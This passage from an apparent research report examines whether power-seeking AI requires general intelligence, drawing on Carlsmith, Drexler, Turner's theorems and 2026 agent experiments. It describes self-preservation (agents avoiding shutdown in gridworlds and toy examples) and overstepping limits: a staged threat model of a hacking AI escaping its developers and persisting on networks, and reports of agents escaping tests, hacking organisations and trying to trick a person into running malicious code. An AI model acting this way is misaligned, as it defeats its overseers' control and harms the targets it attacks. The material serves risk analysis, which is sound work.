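The hypothetical network program from earlier breaks into computers better than any human expert but cannot learn. Suppose a company trained it to test customers' networks, and a fault in the training left it with the goal of making as many successful intrusions as possible over the next ten years. Carlsmith regards planners with long-term objectives as the most typically dangerous ones, because they have time to gain power and use it, and because a temporary sacrifice can serve their goals later. A program whose goal covered only today's test would have much less reason to behave well until its makers trusted it.

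| Stage | What it must know | What it must be able to do | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a reason to leave | Its developers can switch it off or retrain it, and either would mean fewer intrusions | Compare the long-term results of staying and leaving | Nothing, if it is strategically aware |
| Reaching other computers | Which computers could run it, and who looks after them | Break in and copy itself | Permission that only a person can give |
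| Staying there | How companies and police look for intruders and respond to them | Hide, and move on after someone finds it | The ability to learn about new defences |
| Turning access into lasting power | What computing power, money and secrets are worth, and to whom | Keep and use what it has taken | Persuasion, business sense and physical skills |

The early stages require little besides hacking and the knowledge that comes with strategic awareness. WannaCry spread to 150 countries without any understanding. Carlsmith contrasts misaligned AI with a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup. Computer viruses are a closer comparison, he notes, because their makers designed them to replicate, but they still lack agency. The network program would have agency, so if a company began to remove its copies, it could predict the company's next move and plan around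 it.

Recent tests suggest that AI models can already do the hacking itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2026, describes a test in which Anthropic's model attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the testers estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts a month later and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. However, the simulations had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would trigger an alarm, so they are better evidence of an ability to break into a network than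 of an ability to stay there.

AI systems have also broken into real organisations without being instructed to. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations, a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

Staying on a network is harder for a program that can't learn, because defenders fix the weaknesses it relies on and invent new ways to detect it. Its makers could let it keep learning about computer security and nothing else. It would still be specialised, but it would have some ability to learn. Someone who defines general intelligence as the ability to learn could fairly say that the program lasts longer the more of that ability it has.

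Lasting power requires skills besides hacking. The program could steal computing power by hacking alone, but to rent it openly it might have to pass for a legitimate customer, answer questions and pay bills. Sotala suggests that one ability can lead to others, since stolen secrets could help an AI blackmail people. But blackmail takes some social skill too, such as predicting what a frightened person will do, and a program that can do this may still be unable to write a convincing threat. The program also could not repair a power station. Sotala points out that an AI that depends on the human economy risks its own resources by attacking it, and that an AI able to rebuild infrastructure has less to fear from destroying it. A program that can only hack therefore has a reason to avoid the most destructive attacks and to prefer theft or extortion.

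Its goal may not require any of these other skills. A program whose only goal is intrusion doesn't need to govern a country, and might achieve that goal by staying permanently on a few hundred thousand badly protected machines. On Open Philanthropy's form, Carlsmith imagined an AI that copies itself onto the internet and then secretly makes money and improves its abilities. He thought people might never correct this, and that it might become one of many problems the world has to live with. Such a program could do a great deal of damage over time without ever controlling a government, though whether that damage could amount to disempowerment is a separate question.

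Another weakness of a specialist is that people know what to guard. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a discussion of an AI that can only trade shares. One reader feared that it would acquire a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would close the stock markets, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper, before letting one trader become so dominant. Shutting down every computer network would cost far more than shutting a stock exchange, so the cyber agent is in a stronger position than the trader, but its opponents could still concentrate on defending against one kind of attack.

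The AI systems for cyber defence that Aschenbrenner expected could stop a specialised hacker. Carlsmith replied that attackers might have an advantage over such defences, and that there are other ways of getting power, such as deceiving, persuading, coercing or trading with people. A general system could use these other ways, but a specialised hacker could not, so it would have to rely on attackers having the advantage.

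The danger also depends on how good the program is at hacking. Bostrom lists hacking among six "superpowers" that might help an AI take control of the world, but he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The network program could easily meet Carlsmith's standard without meeting Bostrom's. It would then be better than any single security expert, but it would still have to face all of them at once, along with their AI systems.

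### Whether anyone would build one

A system can be possible and dangerous without being economically worthwhile, and Carlsmith considers the economic reasons for and against specialisation. Specialised systems can perform better, just as the best cameras and torches outperform those in a phone. Human economies depend on the division of labour, and engineers can fit a machine to its task far more closely than a school can fit a person to a job. But general systems can be more convenient. People carry a phone because carrying five devices is a nuisance, a factory that changes its product would rather not buy new robots each time, and one assistant who handles the email, diary and travel is easier to deal with than three who have to consult one another. Employers also pay well for broad competence in chief executives and generals, though Carlsmith warns against inferring too much from human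 jobs, since farming can be automated without building a robot that has all of a farmer's skills.

These considerations probably balance out differently in each industry. Carlsmith's point that broad training followed by tuning may be the most efficient method could matter more. Developers adapted GPT-3 to coding this way. It may be the only option for some work, such as designing railway systems, because nobody has enough well-designed examples to train a machine on those alone.

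Most of the evidence since then supports the same conclusion. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes today's agents as large language models with tools attached, and examines 177,436 such tools from public collections, covering November 2024 to February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. People's use of agents is therefore specialised, but the model inside an agent used only to repair code usually knows a great deal about history and medicine as well.

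Developers can still narrow an agent by giving it few tools. Some of the tools in Stein's collection do one thing, such as sending a payment in one system, while others let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period, and the increase came mainly from general-purpose tools. So agents were becoming less restricted here too. The figures are based on downloads and cover only public tools that follow one technical standard, so they can't rule out specialised planners in private or military use.

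Mythos Preview is a general model that does well at hacking, where one might most expect a specialist to do well. Anthropic presented it as a large language model and its most capable model at the time. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and that its skill in them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, another general model, completed 16. OpenAI's coding models GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex did less well than either. This is only weak evidence against specialisation, because OpenAI adapted its coding models from general ones and did not design them for breaking into networks. But Mythos Preview does show that a company could produce a model that is excellent at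 hacking without setting out to build a specialist.

The company in the worked example would therefore most likely start with a general model, connect it to some network tools and tell it to look for weaknesses. The resulting system would have a specialised job but would already have many of the abilities in the last column of the table. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reported that the agents' unauthorised actions in British tests included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. An agent that can try this has abilities beyond hacking, even if its owner only wants it to hack.

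Developers will presumably go on building truly narrow systems where speed or reliability matters most, and Carlsmith expects any APS systems to exist alongside a wide variety of systems that don't meet the criteria. He notes, however, that highly specialised systems may have less need for planning and strategic awareness. According to Sotala, some automatic missile defences give their operators only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. These narrow systems have a lot of responsibility, but their task is to predict a missile's path, and knowing how a ministry reacts to a loss of control would not improve their aim. Someone who wants a narrow system thus has little reason to add strategic awareness. If the training method produces that awareness anyway, as it may with a large language model, it will probably produce much of the general competence too.

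## The view that the abilities can be spread over several systems and people

The owner of a narrow system may have no reason to build strategic awareness into it, but another program or a person could supply that awareness. Carlsmith's definitions allow for this, since a system with advanced capability can consist of many smaller systems, and a planner can consist of parts that do not plan. A collection of systems could therefore meet all three criteria even if no member was generally intelligent or met all three alone.

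### A chief executive in four modules

Carlsmith's toy example is a company that automates the long-term planning of its chief executive. It uses four kinds of module:

- An earnings predictor estimates how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
- A plan generator produces plans that the earnings predictor rates highly.
- An approval predictor estimates whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
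- A task divider breaks a plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to further systems.

Together, these modules work to make money for the company by lawful means, though no single module has that goal. Carlsmith counts the combination as a strategically aware planner, and credits Garfinkel with suggesting this sort of example. Engineers designed this combination to plan. Carlsmith treats separately the possibility that modules might start to behave like an agent through interactions nobody foresaw.

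Such a company could have the problem Carlsmith worries about even if none of its parts schemed. Suppose the plan generator proposes bribing an official through a chain of consultants. The earnings predictor rates the plan highly, and the approval predictor passes it because the judges would see only consultancy fees. A plan that prevented the board from replacing the software might pass in the same way, if the earnings predictor forecast that a replacement would earn less. The combination would be misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, because the fault would lie in the standards it uses to select plans.

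The example divides the planning more convincingly than it divides the knowledge. To rate any plan, the earnings predictor has to model customers, strikes, regulators and wars, as well as what would happen if the board replaced the software, so this one module contains most of what strategic awareness requires. It can't negotiate or write a letter, but someone who counts forecasting as a wide competence could say that the general intelligence is now in the predictor. Engineers could also split the forecasting between modules, such as one for unions and one for regulators. But a strike may change what a regulator does, so some part of the system would still have to combine the forecasts.

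### General intelligence as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies the modular picture to advanced AI as a whole. Its model, "comprehensive AI services", is a growing collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. Some of these services develop new ones. If a client wants a task done that no existing system can do, the development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, and build and test the new system.

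Drexler calls this general intelligence in his report's subtitle. He claims that the collection can have general intelligence even if no agent in it does. His model also separates learning from competence, as Carlsmith wanted. Developers routinely use a learning algorithm to train a system that does not contain the algorithm. The collection can therefore acquire almost any ability, even though a particular translation or design program may be unable to learn anything.

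Drexler also uses translation to argue that broad knowledge can be safe. A translator might do better work if it knew a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry, but each text is a limited task that ends. If developers optimised the system for quality and efficiency, it would focus its knowledge on the text. Acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would make it a worse translator. Drexler concludes that even superintelligent knowledge of the world "need not in itself lead to strategic behavior". Carlsmith could agree, because such a translator does not use its knowledge to plan.

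Drexler and Carlsmith disagree more about who will do the planning. Drexler sees good reasons to hand tactical decisions to machines, since speed can decide a battle or a trade. In strategy, he argues, the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate a machine's advice, so they have little incentive to give up control. Carlsmith agrees that people could perform some of the sub-tasks in a modular system, including oversight, and that this could be a useful check. But he thinks it plausible that competition will push towards fuller automation, because slower humans would hold the machines back. He adds that a human part makes no difference if it does not constrain what the whole system does. An example would be a manager who approves every plan without reading it.

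Developers have since divided work among several AI systems, but those systems are mostly not specialised. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists products that run several copies of a language model on one problem, such as Anthropic's research tool, which coordinates multiple instances of Claude 4. Each copy has the same broad knowledge, even though the copies are given different tasks.

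### Garfinkel and Carlsmith on modular systems

Garfinkel suspected that the difference between unified and modular systems might be extremely important, and on Open Philanthropy's form he suggested that Carlsmith's report concentrate on unified systems. He pointed out that individuals mostly don't perform the tasks in the definition of advanced capability alone. The International Space Station, for example, took a network of thousands of people with different skills, along with many pieces of software. A system that fully automated engineering might be just as dispersed, and "an AI system" would then refer to something rather abstract. Garfinkel thought the definition of an APS system should perhaps exclude a loose network of thousands of models.

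Garfinkel expected several parts of Carlsmith's argument to change if the systems were modular. The history of institutions would be a better guide to their behaviour than human psychology or evolution. It might matter less that neural networks are hard to see inside, and more that large organisations are hard to understand. Serious misalignment might come mostly from how developers connect the models rather than how they train each one. In that case, keeping people involved at certain points would be a more promising safeguard. Overall, he was more optimistic about a world where power-seeking emerged from a whole network than about one where individual systems sought power.

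Carlsmith agreed with the optimism and called the point about the source of misalignment important. For example, he said Google is an agent in some sense, but predicting its behaviour as if it were a very big human would go wrong in many cases. Still, he thought developers could end up with a confusing organisation made of confusing parts. If they need machine learning even for basic mental tasks, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside modules whose rules nobody wrote by hand. He allowed that developers might be able to keep the thinking in each module short-sighted or otherwise limited.

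He was reluctant to exclude modular systems from the definition because he did not want readers to infer that modularity would remove all the problems. He also doubted that modularity matters much in itself. A trained network might have distinct internal parts for distinct tasks, but that would be reassuring only if it helped people understand or control the network.

That last reply seems right, and it narrows the disagreement considerably. The number of modules is little help in judging the risk without knowing what passes between them and who can stop it. An auditor can read written plans passed between four modules and intervene at that point, whereas modules that exchange long strings of numbers might be no easier to oversee than a single network.

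### People who supply the planning

A human can also be one of the parts. An intelligence agency might have a program that breaks into networks and writes persuasive messages better than any person, but makes no plans of its own. Officers choose the targets, decide when to hide and work out how to respond when somebody notices. With a good enough program, a small group of them might take control of a country, or much more, and never give it up. Drexler's model also allows for this. In it, convergent instrumental goals would only hinder the services, but Drexler thinks it would be natural for human organisations that use the services to pursue those goals eagerly.

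One objection is that the officers and the program together meet all three criteria, so the case only moves the agency elsewhere. Someone who thinks the case is distinct can grant this and reply that the location of the agency matters in practice. Laws and access controls can restrain officers, whereas controlling a machine's own objectives is an engineering problem. Officers and programs also have to communicate, which leaves traces, and a person can direct only a limited number of operations at once.

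This reply is a good reason to treat the two dangers differently, but making it means accepting the point about definitions. The limit on human attention also makes the officers less dangerous than a machine that could direct thousands of operations. In any case, Carlsmith's conventions exclude the pair from his argument. He counts an agent with humans as a central part, such as a nation or a corporation, as human. His premises also concern power-seeking that the designers did not intend, whereas the officers intend to seek power.

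The officers and the machine together also have general intelligence, because the officers have it. The case shows that the machine does not need general intelligence itself, and that a danger of this kind can arise without anyone first inventing an artificial substitute for it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence in a way that requires no strategic planner, human or artificial. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As machines take over that work, the dependence weakens, and the loss could happen through a long series of decisions that each looked sensible at the time.

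Carlsmith's argument does not cover this route well, because it requires AI systems that seek power. Garfinkel asked him about a similar case, the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains come to dominate the economy. Carlsmith replied that it would be an edge case for his definition of disempowerment if the emulations took over through voluntary trade that benefited everyone, but most humans would not have wanted the result on reflection. He added that such cases could well matter in practice.

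### What happens when agents divide the work

Carlsmith's criterion for strategic awareness is about the models a system uses in making plans, so a collection does not meet it just because its members know the relevant facts between them. If one agent knows where the spare servers are, another knows when the staff will shut the system down, and a third knows who reads the logs, the collection is strategically aware only if some plan draws on all three facts.

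Language models have had trouble with this kind of pooling. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent held were decisive for the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running the other models in 17% to 36%. More capable models pooled their knowledge better, so the weakness may not last, but this also suggests that a group's ability to combine what it knows depends on its members' intelligence.

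Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each act for a different person while sharing a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. In three of the settings, the results for Claude Opus 5 were as follows:

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team whose agents can communicate |
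|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of the jobs finished, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Value of the changes added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the remaining setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Part of the teams' shortfall comes from divided loyalties, which the modules of a single company would not have. Missing information does not explain all of it either. In the clinic scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's team failed to help some urgent patients, and for 80% of them at least one agent had all the facts but the team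 didn't act on them.

Better instructions closed the gap in some settings. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending a call, the team's success rate rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's original score. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents who knew the release manager's order of priorities did about as well without a leader as with one. So a good procedure can replace a central agent that sees everything, at least where people understand the task well enough to write the procedure and so provide the overview themselves.

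In other experiments the agents shared a goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to teams and to single agents. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 achieved more of the business goals than single agents but followed the developer's ethical standards less closely. When a manager agent split up a task and left a constraint out of a sub-task, the constraint tended to disappear. Agents also stopped emailing those that raised ethical concerns. With Opus 4.5 the ethical gap between teams and single agents nearly closed in two of the three settings, and Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap in OpenAI's models.

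In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each would cost an average of $1,080 per patient. The experiment compared how a team and a single agent running the same model would trade lives against money.

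Teams running Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about one point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the harm once they had noticed it. Across the models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, though the same behaviours explained much less in the news task. Group chats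 and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorised to change any part of it.

These results count against assuming that a collection is safe because its members are. But none of the experiments tested whether a collection would seek power. An agent that ignores a danger to patients because the danger is outside its sub-task might ignore an opportunity to gain power for the same reason. The remedy that worked best on the sepsis task also reintroduces a single agent that can see the whole task.

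The members of each team also ran the same general model, so the experiments divided roles or information but not abilities. Each programmer in the sepsis task could have understood what a missed case meant. A specialised module might have no concept of a patient, and it would then depend entirely on its designers to connect it to a system that had one.

Capability is easier to spread than awareness when the work splits into independent pieces. Anthropic also set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, with a shared forum and no assigned roles. The agents, which ran Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, made their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. If one agent missed a flaw, it didn't spoil another's work. A campaign to gain and keep power would have more steps that depend on one another, and the evidence on coordination is weaker for that kind of work.

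### Whether the collection is itself general

Someone who thinks the criteria presuppose general intelligence can answer all these cases by saying that the collection is general even if no member is. Drexler would accept this for a full range of services. But this answer gives up the claim that a single system must be general. A company could test each of its modules for AGI, find none, and still be running an APS system. The same problem affects any rule that applies to one model at a time.

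The answer also risks becoming uninformative, because if any collection with wide abilities counts as generally intelligent, then so does a city. To avoid this, its defender has to require some unity among the abilities, for example that a single plan can use all of them. The four-module chief executive meets that requirement, while thousands of unconnected services do not, though they also do not pose the danger of a single planner.

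Even a unified collection may fall well short of general intelligence. A company could connect a hacking program, a forecaster of human behaviour and a program that writes convincing messages, and use a simple search routine to choose among plans. The combination might meet all three criteria even though it has only three abilities and cannot learn a fourth. If general intelligence is the ability to learn, this combination has none, whereas Drexler's collection has a lot because it can develop new services. If general intelligence is the range of tasks a system can do, the combination has some, but far less than a person.

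The search routine could be very simple, just as AlphaGo's was simple compared with the networks that suggested its moves and judged its positions. It would need no model of banks or ministries if the forecaster could score a whole plan. But the forecaster would then have to model how a break-in, a message and an official's reaction affect one another. If no single module did that, the routine would have to work out these effects from separate forecasts, which is much harder than picking the highest score. Spreading the abilities over several systems therefore removes the need for one machine that can do everything, but leaves open whether some part must model how all the steps of a plan interact.

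## Whether a planner can model power without general competence: theorems and toy worlds

A planner only needs a model of the world it acts in, and researchers can make that world as small as they like. In a small enough world, a program could model exactly what would happen if someone switched it off, and little else. Such worlds are useful for testing whether understanding power requires general competence, though the results may not carry over to a world with institutions such as banks and government ministries.

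### An off-switch on a grid

One early test is the off-switch task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues. The agent moves one square at a time through a warehouse, losing a point with every step and gaining 50 points for reaching a goal. Its path leads through a narrow corridor, where one square has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the attempt ends. A frozen agent keeps losing a point per step, and an attempt can last 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a detour. Leike and colleagues wanted agents to ignore the button, because people sometimes need to stop a machine, for example before it hits a warehouse worker.

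*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for both routes. If nothing interrupts the agent, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, while the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38. An agent that freezes loses 100 points over the whole attempt. If $p$ is the chance of an interruption, the average score on the direct route is

$$42(1-p) - 100p = 42 - 142p$$

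The direct route averages less than 38 points whenever $p$ is above about 2.8%. At the actual value of 50%, it averages −29 points, so an agent that only maximizes its score should press the button.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs on the task, A2C and Rainbow, using small neural networks of the same size. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as theory had predicted, because it learns which route would be best if followed without interruption, so a forced stop does not count against the route. This worked only after a small change that made Rainbow learn from the move the interruption forced on it rather than the move it had chosen. Both programs were given the same grid, so the difference came from how they learned rather than how much information they had.

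A2C learned its route by trial and error, without planning. It only had to associate a few squares with a higher score, and it had no model of itself as a program or of anyone having a reason to stop it. The experiment therefore shows that a system can avoid shutdown without general intelligence or strategic awareness.

But A2C had to practice for a million steps, which is at least 10,000 attempts. On Open Philanthropy's review form, Garfinkel imagined a Bond villain who had to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Somebody would notice his early failures and stop him. A planner can avoid this by making its mistakes in a simulation. Carlsmith replied that he cared about planning mainly because a strategically aware planner is in a position to notice that power would help it.

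Foresight on this scale is also easy to build. A simple search program that knew the rules of the grid could find the button route at its first attempt, with a model of 56 squares. This planner would correctly represent the effects of its own shutdown and be incompetent at everything else. But it would fall far short of Carlsmith's strategic awareness, because its model contains no people. Pressing the button always has the same effect on the grid, whereas in a real warehouse the effect would depend on who noticed and what they did next.

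### The coffee robot

The same issue came up in a 2019 exchange. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it dominate others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in the online discussion that followed. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button with which the robot can switch off the human. A robot that maximises its reward will press the button, without any hatred or survival instinct. Pressing it loses the robot no reward, so the 2.8% threshold on the grid becomes zero here, and any risk of being switched off is enough to make the robot press.

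LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee. He thought designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards, and that they could correct a machine's objectives when problems appeared, much as laws correct the behaviour of people and companies. Zador added that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate. Russell answered that he had only stated what was best in the toy world he had defined. He also argued that people do give powerful systems the wrong objectives, citing Facebook, which had once maximised clicks and later had to stop.

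Neither side claimed that the robot would need general intelligence to see that the button was useful. They disagreed about objectives and safeguards. But knowledge matters to Zador's point, because retaliation makes pressing the button riskier. A robot that knew nothing about retaliation might attack when it was bound to lose, whereas one that understood people better might leave them alone or wait for a safer opportunity. Wider knowledge could therefore make an attack less likely, but more dangerous if it happened.

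LeCun also said that nobody yet had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world, rather than in games and simple simulations. That was fair in 2019, but it is out of date now that developers run language models as agents.

### A theorem about power

Russell's robot has a single goal, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about most goals. The proof uses Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

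In their main example, an agent at a fork can go left, go right or shut down. In the left-hand room there is one state in which it can stay for ever, and in the right-hand room there are two. If it shuts down, it stays off. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its numbers among the states.
2. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room. Whatever the agent can do on the left, it can do the equivalent on the right, and it has an extra option there.
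3. Suppose that one shuffling makes left the best choice. Swap the rewards on the left with those of the matching states on the right, and right becomes the best choice.
4. Every shuffling that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so those favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right.
5. Similar reasoning applies to shutdown, which is a single state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent cares about its average reward in the long run, most shufflings make it best to stay on, because that gives access to more states in which it could settle.

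Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later quantified this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In the example, at least three-quarters of the shufflings make it best to avoid shutdown, roughly because the off state is only one of four where the agent could stay forever.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of an agent in state $s$ is

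$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a randomly chosen reward function, $V^{*}_{R}$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent in the right-hand room can have a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

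The proof works in a world of eight states and does not depend on how many skills the agent has, so the usefulness of staying on does not presuppose general intelligence. However, the proof assumes an optimal policy, which is easy to find for eight states but much harder for the human world. There, the policy would have to respond perfectly to everything that affected its reward, which would usually take an enormous breadth of skills. The theorem covers optimal agents in worlds of any finite size, but a specialised system in the human world is not optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

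### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics but denies that it shows agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Turner and colleagues' results are mostly about avoiding shutdown, and by "power" they mean only being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent that wants to save whales has more of this power when it is switched on. Concluding that it would disempower humanity also requires knowing its goals and what it would do to achieve them. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

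Thorstad also shows how much the result depends on how one counts states. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms, and by the same theorem most shufflings now favour going there. Designers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad has sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and would not be tempted, but that reply abandons the counting argument that was supposed to make shutdown unattractive.

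Thorstad's other objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on shuffled versions of them. An agent that gives 3 points to being off and at most 2 to anything else will shut itself down, no matter how many shufflings would have made it stay on. The shufflings matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her, and the many crimes he could commit instead do not make him more likely to commit one.

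Garfinkel made much the same point on Open Philanthropy's form with a toy car that can leave its engine off or turn it on and choose a speed. Turning the engine on is optimal for nearly all goals because it makes vastly more journeys possible. But a trainer who wants the engine off only has to give negative feedback whenever the car turns it on. Adding thousands of finer speed settings would multiply the possible journeys without making the training harder. The toy car doesn't plan, though, and Carlsmith replied that a system that has learned to plan may do things nobody rewarded.

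The objections weaken the inference from the theorem to what real agents will want, but they don't challenge the point that a small planner can represent the advantage of staying on. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), does include an objection about knowledge. Thorstad complains that such arguments treat agents as wise enough to disempower humanity, yet model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that cannot capture human thinking. If defeating humanity takes rich representations and flexible reasoning, an agent capable of it might also understand the reasons against doing it. This makes the simple agents in the theorem a poor guide to dangerous ones. It doesn't show that an agent that understood those reasons would act on them, which Carlsmith treats as a separate matter.

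### From breadth to a world model

Turner and colleagues started from an environment and worked out what the best agents in it would do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, started from what an agent can do and worked out what it must know. They proved that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, even if nobody built one into it. Their proof makes these assumptions:

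- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules never change. The agent always sees the current state.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- People can give the agent goals that combine several sub-goals, in order or as alternatives. For example, they might tell a maintenance robot either to carry out a series of repairs or to find an engineer and raise the alarm.
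- For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate reconstructed from the agent. The method resembles finding out how likely a gambler thinks rain is by offering a choice of bets. Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals, and its choice shows which alternative is more likely to succeed.

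If an action works half the time, a model recovered from an agent's choices will misestimate that probability by at most 0.1, provided the agent is perfect at goals with 51 sub-goals. The same limit holds for an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, if it can handle goals with 201 sub-goals. With only two sub-goals, the limit for a perfect agent is about 0.7, which gives hardly any information. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover a useful model from the choices of agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action.

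*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that do not see the whole environment. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents, because the proof needs only goals that combine two different sub-goals. A fairly specialised agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions more easily.

The theorem shows that an agent competent at a broad enough range of goals must have a world model, but it doesn't show the converse. A flight simulator predicts how an aircraft will respond to any movement of the controls, but it cannot pilot one to a destination. "General" here also means only competence at many goals in one environment, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure adds up success over very many environments. An agent that could visit the squares of a small grid in any order would be general in the theorem's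 sense, though its world model would cover only the grid.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a broadly competent agent understands power. If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, the error in the estimated probability could still be about 0.6 percentage points, or six times the true figure, even for a perfect agent with 51 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such rare transitions. An agent could therefore be excellent at most long tasks and have little idea how likely the police are to raid its data centre. The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because the proof assumes that the agent can always reach any other state from its current one.

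The theorem does support a more modest claim, that a system which is reliably good at long tasks involving people and institutions probably has a fairly accurate model of those people and institutions. This is some reason to think the criteria and general intelligence will tend to occur together, but a system could still know one part of human life well and little about the rest.

### Leaving power out of the model

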